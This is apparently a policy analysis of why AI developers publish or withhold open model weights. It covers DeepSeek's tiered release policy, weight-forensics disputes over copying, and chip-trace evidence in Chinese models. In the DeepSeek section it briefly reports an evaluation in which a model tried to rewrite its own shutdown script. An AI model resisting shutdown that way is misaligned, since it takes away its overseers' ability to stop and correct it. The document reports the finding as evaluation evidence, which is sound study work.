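OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models but offer their most capable models only through services they control. Lambert and Brand compared new models' early downloads with targets based on earlier models of similar size. OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120B, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super both reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell below its target. An American developer can therefore win a large share of open-model users without publishing its best models.

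Nvidia has a different motive. It sells the chips that most open models run on, so it profits when more companies host models themselves, whoever trained them. Hugging Face counts Nvidia as the most active contributor among large technology companies.

Developers with too few chips to serve a flagship model themselves tend to gain the most from publishing it. OpenAI and Google have far larger clusters, so they could more easily carry out a big undeclared training run. They already keep their flagships private for commercial reasons, so the threat of forensic scrutiny would change little about what they publish. The threat would put more pressure on a company such as Moonshot, which would lose the use of other companies' hardware if it withheld its weights.

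### DeepSeek's safety conditions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that makes safety an explicit reason to withhold weights. A model cleared for its website and API now needs separate approval before its weights can be published. Liu (2026) explains the reasoning in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese business news report: DeepSeek can put safety filters around a model on its own servers, but those filters don't come with downloaded weights, and DeepSeek loses much of its control over how people use the model.

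The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the conditions for each tier:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
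|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, tests without service filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines |

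DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without its service filters, including those in the lowest tier. In an outside evaluation published about a week earlier, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

The boundaries move as other developers publish. If Moonshot releases a stronger model in some risk area, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 there becomes L1 and needs less scrutiny. If rivals published fewer models, more of DeepSeek's would match or beat the best open one and so need more scrutiny.

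The policy also relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis for models in the highest tier, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises when these conflict with commercial interests. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company remains committed to open weights, partly because they improve transparency. DeepSeek thus presents outside inspection as an advantage of publishing.

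If DeepSeek later offers a model only through its API, outsiders can partly check whether safety explains the decision. They can test the service in the four risk areas and compare the results with those of the best open models. A model that matches the leading closed systems at cyberattacks could plausibly have failed the review. If the model is weaker than existing open models in all four areas, it should be in the lowest tier, so safety would be a poor explanation for withholding it. The comparison would be rough, because DeepSeek runs its own tests without the filters on its public service.

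### What the silence about forensics proves

None of the developers in these cases has publicly named forensic exposure as a reason for withholding a model. Alibaba's and Z.ai's decisions to withhold models have a commercial explanation, Meta's has been linked to competition, and DeepSeek's policy concerns misuse and loss of control. Outside analysts such as Webster and ChinaTalk don't propose forensic exposure as a reason either.

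Developers' and analysts' silence about forensic scrutiny is weak evidence that it plays no part in decisions to stop publishing weights. Suppose fear of scrutiny contributes to one closure in ten, and a developer motivated by it admits this one time in twenty. Hearing no admission then lowers the probability that fear contributed to a particular closure only from 10% to about 9.5%. The analysts' silence adds a little more evidence because they have no secret to protect, but they can't see a company's private deliberations and may not have considered the possibility.

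Developers' behaviour is more informative than their explanations. Alibaba released its largest open model within months of the spring closures, and Moonshot published K3 with a detailed account of how it had built the model. A company worried about what its weights might reveal would probably keep its largest models closed, or at least publish them with fewer technical details.

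## What did developers do after outsiders found problems in their published weights?

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders examined the published weights of three developers and accused them of building on another company's model without saying so. None of the three stopped publishing weights. Huawei and the South Korean company Upstage later released larger models, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, left its disputed model online.

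Each developer in these cases had seen what outsiders could do with its weights before deciding what to publish next, so the cases test part of the hypothesis. They test only part of it because nobody alleged a breach of a compute cap and the main penalty was embarrassment. Such disputes go back at least to 2023, when programmers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the same design as Meta's Llama with some components renamed.

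### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Huawei said it had trained the 72-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had made the model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts design and training the result further.

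The test uses the four tables of weights in each layer that control how the model carries information between tokens. It calculates each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. Plotting these values layer by layer gives four curves per model. The test then puts the curves on a common scale, stretches the shorter ones if two models have different numbers of layers, and calculates how closely the two models' curves rise and fall together.

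Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four tables, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also detected a known case of upcycling, in which Alibaba turned its own Qwen-1.8B into a mixture-of-experts model. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues gave no false-positive rate.

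Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had not built its model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had used some open-source code and had labelled it properly. Reusing code would explain the copyright notice but not the similar weights. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

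In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang ran a stronger test in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025), comparing the lists of numbers that Pangu and Qwen store for the 101,486 tokens they share. Zhang calculated the rotation that best lined up one model's lists with the other's. This rotation should look random if the models were trained independently, but it was close to a simple reshuffling, in which each position in one model's lists matches a single position in the other's. Zhang put the odds of such a match arising by chance at less than one in 10^3,000,000 and concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen's weights.

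That figure is too precise to take literally, and Zhang acknowledges that rounding errors could weaken it a great deal. The control experiments are more persuasive. The method found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, or between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Zhang also trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets. Models with the same starting point matched even when their training data differed, while models that shared only their data did not. Weights can't show which of two related models came first, so Zhang relied on the release dates, which were about nine months apart.

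*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later compared several tests on more than 110 pairs of open models. The HonestAGI test correctly gave high scores to models built from the same base. But it often failed to separate independently trained models from different-sized models in one series, and the scores of these two groups overlapped around a cut-off of 0.92. The paper's scores are on a different scale from the 0.927 for Pangu, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The HonestAGI test gave a good reason to investigate Huawei, but most of the evidence for copying comes from Zhang's test.

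Huawei kept releasing model weights. On 15 October 2025 it released a model with 718 billion parameters, ten times as many as the disputed one, according to its developer site (昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025)). In summer 2026 it followed with openPangu-2.0-Flash (92 billion) and openPangu-2.0-Pro (505 billion). The Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said the Pro model was smaller than the 2025 one because Huawei was supplying much of its computing capacity to other Chinese companies and had little left for itself, as 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) reports.

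Huawei also volunteered that it had trained the Pro model on about 34 trillion tokens, a number that outsiders can't read from the weights. With 18 billion active parameters, that comes to 6 × 18 × 10^9 × 34 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. But the technical report doesn't compare the model's performance with that of other companies' models, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026).

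In September 2026 Huawei added the code for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026)). The code wouldn't have settled the earlier dispute, because it can train a model from scratch or continue from existing weights (李's *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (2026)). An outsider would still need records of the actual run. Huawei has a commercial reason for this openness. It wants to draw more developers into its ecosystem, Digitimes reports, and it designed the new models around its own chips.

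### Upstage's Solar Open

Upstage built Solar Open 100B for a South Korean government project to develop independent AI models, and said it had trained the model from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the rival company Sionic AI, alleged on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. He reported a similarity of 96.8%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The project's evaluation was due in mid-January.

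Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each layer. He used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so nearly any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the Pearson correlation, which for these lists is −1.

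Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 watched online. Digital Today reports that he called the similarity a statistical illusion and asked for an apology. Kim said the compared weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. He said Upstage could borrow architectural ideas and still train from scratch, but that reusing another model's trained weights would be different.

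Ko's company then revised its conclusion. In Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the comparison includes a model known to come from GLM and one known to be unrelated:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which another developer fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

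The unrelated Microsoft model resembled Solar Open more closely than GLM did on the original measure. Layers in the same position in Solar Open and GLM were barely more alike (0.95) than layers in different positions (0.94), whereas copying should have made the difference clear. Sionic AI cautioned that LayerNorm weights alone can't rule out copying, so the logs and checkpoints are an important part of Upstage's defence.

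The dispute ended within about two days, and South Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives. Upstage published a technical report on Solar Open 100B and later released the weights of a larger model, *Solar Open 2 250B*. Its model card lists 12 trillion pre-training tokens and 2 million GPU hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

Upstage's figures show how disclosure can raise new questions for an honest developer. With 15 billion active parameters, the usual formula for training compute gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. But even if the B200s were no faster than Nvidia's older Hopper chips, 2 million chip hours at 35% utilisation would come to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much. Trial runs, reinforcement learning or low utilisation could easily explain the gap. An inspector enforcing a cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would still have to ask about it, and might never have noticed it if Upstage had left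 out the chip hours.

### Rakuten's configuration file

Outsiders linked Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek-V3 without statistical analysis. Rakuten released the model on 17 March 2026 as part of a Japanese government programme and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten (2026)). Less than a day later, according to KOCPC, developers noticed that its configuration file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". Its number of layers and width also matched DeepSeek-V3's.

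A configuration file shows a shared design, but that alone doesn't prove shared weights. Copying was less of an issue here than credit, because DeepSeek's licence allows reuse. Critics accused Rakuten of removing that licence and releasing the model under terms of its own choosing. Rakuten then added a notice file. Its model card describes the model as "leveraging the best from the open-source community", without naming DeepSeek there.

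### What each developer published next

| Developer | Before or during the dispute | Afterwards | Weights | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Pangu Pro MoE, 72 billion parameters | Models with 718 billion, 92 billion and 505 billion | More | More: training code added in 2026 |
| Upstage | Solar Open, 102 billion | Solar Open 2, 250 billion | More | More during the dispute: logs and checkpoints; later card gives tokens and chip hours |
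| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0, 671 billion | Same model still available | Same | Slightly more: notice file added |

The table doesn't show that the accusations caused anyone to publish more. Huawei was trying to win users for its chips, and Upstage was taking part in a government programme. Both might have released the same models, or even more, without a dispute. Three cases are also too few to rule out a large deterrent effect. If half of accused developers stopped publishing because of the accusation, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all three continued.

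In at least one earlier case, in 2024, a small student team took down Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, after outsiders showed that the team had copied a Chinese model, MiniCPM. According to Zhang, the evidence was that both models could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that MiniCPM's developers had included in their training data. A student team has less reason than Huawei to defend a product line, so developers may respond differently to strong evidence.

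A model's origin can also become known when its weights are kept private. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor faced criticism for building a feature on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without credit, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. Cursor was selling a product, however, rather than publishing weights.

### The cost of false alarms

The accusation against Upstage is the clearest example of one based on a bad test. The company had to organise a public defence on 2 January, during a national competition, and show rivals records that developers normally keep private. An honest developer that hadn't saved its checkpoints would have had much less evidence to offer.

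The accusation was easier to answer than most. Ko had put his name to it and described his measure, so anyone could repeat the calculation, and unrelated models were available for comparison. An intelligence agency that accused a developer of exceeding a compute cap might keep its method secret, and there would be no simple correlation to recalculate.

Published alternatives to the bad test can also make unrelated models look related. Sionic AI recommended two other methods, HuRef and REEF, as more robust. REEF compares how models represent the same text internally. Zhang found that it gave similarities above 0.8 for some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Meta and Alibaba developed separately. This may be because models trained on vast amounts of similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *FNF* (2026) reports that the same kind of measure gives high scores to unrelated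 models.

*SELF* (2025) describes how a dishonest accuser could manipulate HuRef by choosing input tokens that make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B appear to be a copy of Meta's Llama2-7B. A company could use such a false match to damage a competitor, and a government could use it to justify action against a rival state. Agreeing on the test and its inputs in advance would make this manipulation harder. After the Solar Open dispute, South Korean companies called for a scientific and transparent system for checking where models come from, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

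### Why compute accusations could have the opposite effect

A developer accused of copying is alleged to have done less training than it claimed, so it can defend itself by showing how much it did. This is why logs and checkpoints were so useful to Upstage. But if a developer accused of breaking a compute cap did train more than it declared, the same records would prove it.

The extra openness that followed the Pangu and Solar Open disputes is therefore a poor guide to how a treaty violator would behave. It better indicates how a compliant developer might respond, if that developer could show inspectors its records without revealing its methods to competitors.

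Even if Zhang is right about Pangu, Huawei suffered only some bad publicity, which is far milder than the sanctions in the draft agreement. The three cases also include only developers that had already chosen to publish their weights. Another company may have seen Upstage defend itself and quietly decided to keep its own weights private.

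## Did American accusations over chips and distillation stop Chinese releases?

In 2026 American officials accused two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models and of training models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China. Both companies still published their weights, even though these accusations, unlike the copying disputes, came with the threat of government sanctions.

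Officials released no technical evidence in either case and made each accusation before the weights were public. In November an independent researcher found traces of the restricted chips in the weights. Neither company had much reason to expect this when it published them.

### DeepSeek V4

A senior Trump administration official said on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and thought the model had probably learned from the outputs of models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

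The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips, but didn't specify whether they were in the weights, the accompanying software or the documentation. The prediction bears on the hypothesis because the official assumed that a developer worries about what outsiders could learn from a release. However, the official still expected DeepSeek to release the model.

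DeepSeek was due to release V4, its next flagship model, as early as the following week. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an Unemployment Labs study of hardware traces in published weights, lists V4's release in April. A nervous company might have used the extra weeks to check its files, but AI model launches also slip for many ordinary reasons, and nothing on record ties this delay to the accusation.

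Other developers soon built on DeepSeek's work. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Because DeepSeek had published the weights, Huawei could use the model to demonstrate its own chips.

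In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need licences, which are hard to get, to sell to listed companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that, despite the accusation, the administration had held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing.

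The Department of Homeland Security did impose one penalty in October, an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. They found it unclear how the order would apply to models that other companies have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's. Their list of new open models that month included a DeepSeek update, V4.1 Flash 1017, so DeepSeek was still releasing open models eight months after the accusation.

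DeepSeek has made a more visible change in the hardware it supports. On 30 September it announced a partnership with Huawei to develop programming tools for Ascend chips, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports. By 2 December it had released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on those chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If scrutiny contributed to this, it pushed DeepSeek towards chips that American rules don't control without making it less open. But running a finished model on Huawei chips is different from training one on them, and DeepSeek would have wanted an alternative to Nvidia anyway.

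### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July as an online service, with the weights to follow. Seven days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of large-scale distillation of American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300 Blackwell chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios published no evidence for any of this, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

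Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that Washington could sanction Chinese labs for stealing intellectual property. He added that the administration supports open-source models, and later wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The closest thing to a reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

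Two weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be long enough to use another model's answers in a late round of post-training. The starting date is also uncertain. A ban had briefly cut off overseas access to Fable 5 earlier that summer, so some people may have used the model before 1 July. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed distillation. Xian's joke also didn't address the chip allegation.

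Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July but did not disclose which chips it had used for training. For two earlier models, Kimi K2 and K2.5, Moonshot had named Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip from the generation before Blackwell.

That would fit a developer worried about scrutiny, but many developers don't disclose which chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on the site, and for more than 40% of them there was no public information about the chips used in training. Moonshot may also have wanted to protect its suppliers or its negotiating position.

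It published again in November, when it released Kimi K3.1-Pro.

### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

Press reports give two different accounts of K3's hardware. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, the most powerful Hopper chips. A second article in The Next Web reported that Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and would not name the chips. Someone familiar with Moonshot also confirmed that the company could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia.

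The Information instead reported that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips belonging to two Chinese companies, neither of which alone had enough to train K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* summarises that report.

| Account | Chips | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios | GB300 servers that Moonshot acquired, and GB300s in Thailand | Not disclosed | Whether these chips trained K3 |
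| Bloomberg | About 20,000 Hopper chips through Alibaba, with separate access to Blackwells abroad | Unnamed sources | The exact chip, which Alibaba disputes, and where the cluster is |
| The Information | Blackwells in two Chinese companies' data centres | Unnamed sources | How those companies obtained them |
| Unemployment Labs | GB200 or GB300 when Moonshot created the initial weights | K3's published weights | Location, ownership, legality and the hardware for the rest of training |

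These accounts have different legal consequences. Selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies breaks American export rules, while renting time on chips in a third country is generally legal. Moonshot's source did not specify whether the company rented or bought its access in Southeast Asia, so Moonshot could have used some of the chips lawfully even if every report about Blackwell is correct. It would have more difficulty defending the use of servers it bought or chips brought into China without a licence.

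The Commerce Department opened a formal inquiry into whether Chinese companies were gaining access to advanced American chips. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026), a Digitimes report, describes a government investigation of Moonshot that covers the GB300s and the alleged use of Fable's outputs. Investigators had apparently announced no findings by early December.

### What the weights revealed in November

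On 12 November Will DePue of Unemployment Labs published the first technical evidence about the chips, using only the developers' published weights. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) identifies DePue as a former OpenAI employee.

Before training, software fills a model's tables with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The chip's processor cores share this work, so the same seed can produce a different arrangement on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue recovered these traces and searched for a combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them.

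DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, which fits Nvidia's B200 and B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro matched a chip with 152 cores, which fits the GB200 and GB300. All four chips belong to the Blackwell generation. Earlier models from the two companies matched Hopper chips, as the companies had said. One model each from MiniMax and Ant Group also matched a Blackwell chip.

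DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so the best match by chance alone should be about 8 standard deviations above the background. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. For V4-Flash and K3, DePue also confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips.

The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That result is still statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, although the matches are large enough to make errors by pure chance very unlikely. A systematic mistake is still possible if, for example, other hardware produces the same pattern. Unemployment Labs identified one candidate, specially configured AMD chips, which also need a licence for export to China. DePue ruled them out for V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for the other five. Tom's Hardware's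 *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls the evidence strong.

The traces show which chip created the initial weights. A developer would normally train on the same kind of chip, but it could then move the run to another cluster. Both press accounts of K3 could therefore be true. Moonshot could have started on Blackwells and done later work on Alibaba's Hopper chips, or used the Alibaba cluster for experiments and for serving customers. The traces fit badly with the idea that Moonshot used only Hopper chips.

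DePue estimates that K3's final training run needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000. The estimate uses the 6ND formula and assumes 35% utilisation. The chip traces can't show how much compute the training used, which an inspector enforcing a compute cap would need to know.

DePue writes that the findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies gained access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. The findings support the part of Kratsios's allegation about the type of chip, but have no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled Fable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that K3 learned from Mythos, another Anthropic model.

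The traces in the newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Tencent matched Hopper chips, so publishing the weights gave these companies some protection against a similar accusation. The protection is incomplete because H800, H100 and H200 chips, which American rules have treated differently, leave the same traces.

### Would withholding the weights have helped?

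The accusations can't have relied on the disputed weights. The official spoke about DeepSeek's model before its release, and Kratsios accused Moonshot five days before K3's weights were public. The officials may have drawn on intelligence, supplier records or informants. Evidence of distillation would more likely come from the American companies, which can examine their own customers' activity whether or not a Chinese developer publishes anything. Kratsios could have made the same allegation even if Moonshot had kept K3 behind its API.

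However, withholding the weights would have denied DePue the evidence that later supported the chip allegation. Publishing them let outsiders check an official's unsupported statement. V4's weights had been public since April, so researchers had months to find a way to do this.

Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, also has signs of Blackwell. It is built mostly on Hopper-era weights, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. A capable investigator could have noticed Moonshot's access to Blackwell in June, before Kratsios mentioned it. Withholding K3 in July would have hidden the stronger evidence about the flagship, but not the evidence already public in K2.7-Code.

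Neither company could easily have foreseen the result of DePue's study, which appeared seven months after V4 and more than three months after K3's weights. In July Moonshot had little reason to expect its weights to identify its chips, so it would have seen little added risk of detection in publishing them. The two releases show how developers behave when the government already suspects them and their weights seem to add little evidence, but much less about how a developer would behave if it knew its weights would incriminate it.

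### Why did both companies publish?

Moonshot was already committed to releasing K3. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported that the model would be public by 27 July. Cancelling with five days left would have disappointed the companies preparing to host it and could have looked like an admission. This commitment explains the K3 date well but the other releases poorly, since DeepSeek had up to two months between the accusation and V4's release, and Moonshot had more than three months to reconsider before K3.1-Pro.

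Doubts about whether Washington would act explain more. DeepSeek's Entity List designation had stalled despite the committee's approval, and Bessent raised sanctions only as a possibility. The administration was also loosening some chip controls. In a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published in November, senior Democrats in both houses of Congress objected that the Commerce Department had approved sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies with ties to the state and the military. They also cited reports that the department had suspended a separate smuggling inquiry into an Nvidia customer after hearing from Nvidia. These Democrats are political opponents of the administration, but the H200 decision was public.

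American companies gave Moonshot another reason to doubt that Washington would move against open models. By the day after K3's weights were released, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a ban on open-weight models, even though Anthropic was the alleged victim of the distillation. He favoured controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for powerful models, open or closed. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter against extra restrictions on open weights.

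The threats could still hurt the companies. The procurement order penalized DeepSeek, and Moonshot was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion. The Next Web notes that sanctions could keep American investors away from Moonshot, even though they could not take K3 away from people who had downloaded it.

Sanctions of that kind would punish Moonshot for how it trained the model, whether or not it published the weights. They could make early publication more attractive, because downloaded weights remain usable after a government cuts off a company's paid services. The main exception would be licence income from American hosts, which sanctions could cut off.

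The perceived risk of sanctions matters more than their size, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose sanctions would cut Moonshot's $50 billion valuation by a fifth, or $10 billion. If Moonshot thought that publishing K3 would raise the chance of sanctions by half a percentage point, the expected cost was $50 million. That is less than the $90 million a year in licence income in the earlier invented example, even before counting the hosting capacity that Moonshot needed. If Moonshot had known about DePue's method and put the increase at five points, the expected cost would have been $500 million, and publishing would have looked much less attractive. The percentages are invented, but they show that a company could decide to publish either because the benefit is large or because it thinks detection is unlikely.

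The companies may also have had less to fear because the allegations were false. This now looks unlikely for the narrow claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but it remains quite possible that their use was lawful, or that Moonshot never distilled Fable. Shen reports that AI experts called the distillation claims "political" and "reckless", and disputed whether using a model's outputs is theft at all. The releases don't help settle whether the allegations were true, because a company that had broken the rules but thought its weights wouldn't reveal it would have published as readily as an innocent one.

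The most plausible explanation is that there were strong commercial reasons to publish, and withholding the weights would hardly have reduced the American threat. Moonshot's earlier commitment probably determined the timing. The evidence can't show how much the value of publishing mattered and how much doubts that the United States would follow through did, because both were present throughout.

### After the November findings

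Developers now know that outsiders may be able to identify a restricted chip from published weights, so the next flagship releases will be a better test than V4 or K3. Moonshot is reportedly looking for more Blackwell chips for its next model. If it uses them and publishes the weights, it will have decided that the benefits outweigh a known risk. If it publishes a model trained on permitted chips, scrutiny may have discouraged the use of restricted hardware without reducing openness. An API-only release would be consistent with the hypothesis that scrutiny discourages open releases, although Moonshot might choose one for commercial or safety reasons.

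Political pressure continued after the study. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their investigation covered the models' origins and training, and possible unauthorised distillation. By early December, Washington had apparently not put DeepSeek or Moonshot on the Entity List.

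DeepSeek's new safety policy, which includes a separate approval for publishing weights, appeared on 3 December, three weeks after DePue's study. The timing is too weak to support a link between the two, though a suspicious reader could see the policy as preparation for withholding weights without mentioning chips. The policy addresses misuse and loss of control, probably took more than three weeks to prepare, and appeared only a day or so after DeepSeek released its Huawei code.

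## Do export rules and compute thresholds push developers from weights to APIs?

A government can regulate a model's release directly by making it harder to publish the weights than to sell access through an API. China proposed such a rule in October 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets lighter requirements for most open models than for closed ones, but not for the largest open models. Among measures whose effects can be observed, these two are the closest to a treaty, although neither bans training runs for being too large.

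### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, 商务部 (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce, issued Announcement No. 48 with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. The ministries also ordered companies, with immediate effect, to register before exporting anything on the proposed list.

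An annex sets out the tests for large models. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

Other tests depend on the training data. Companies could not export a model that they trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offered as a service. A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence. These tests apply to models of any size, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

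The catalogue controls the transfer of technology out of China, so a developer's choice of release matters a great deal. The ministry's spokesperson went through the main cases in written answers to reporters:

| What the developer of a restricted model does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
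| Relies on technology that is already public through open-source release | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar relief |
| Installs the model on other machines abroad | Export licence, unless officials consider the risk controllable |

The spokesperson said that with an automatic licence, companies could usually export as soon as they filed. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open-source releases can use automatic licences and that the controls do not cover earlier ones.

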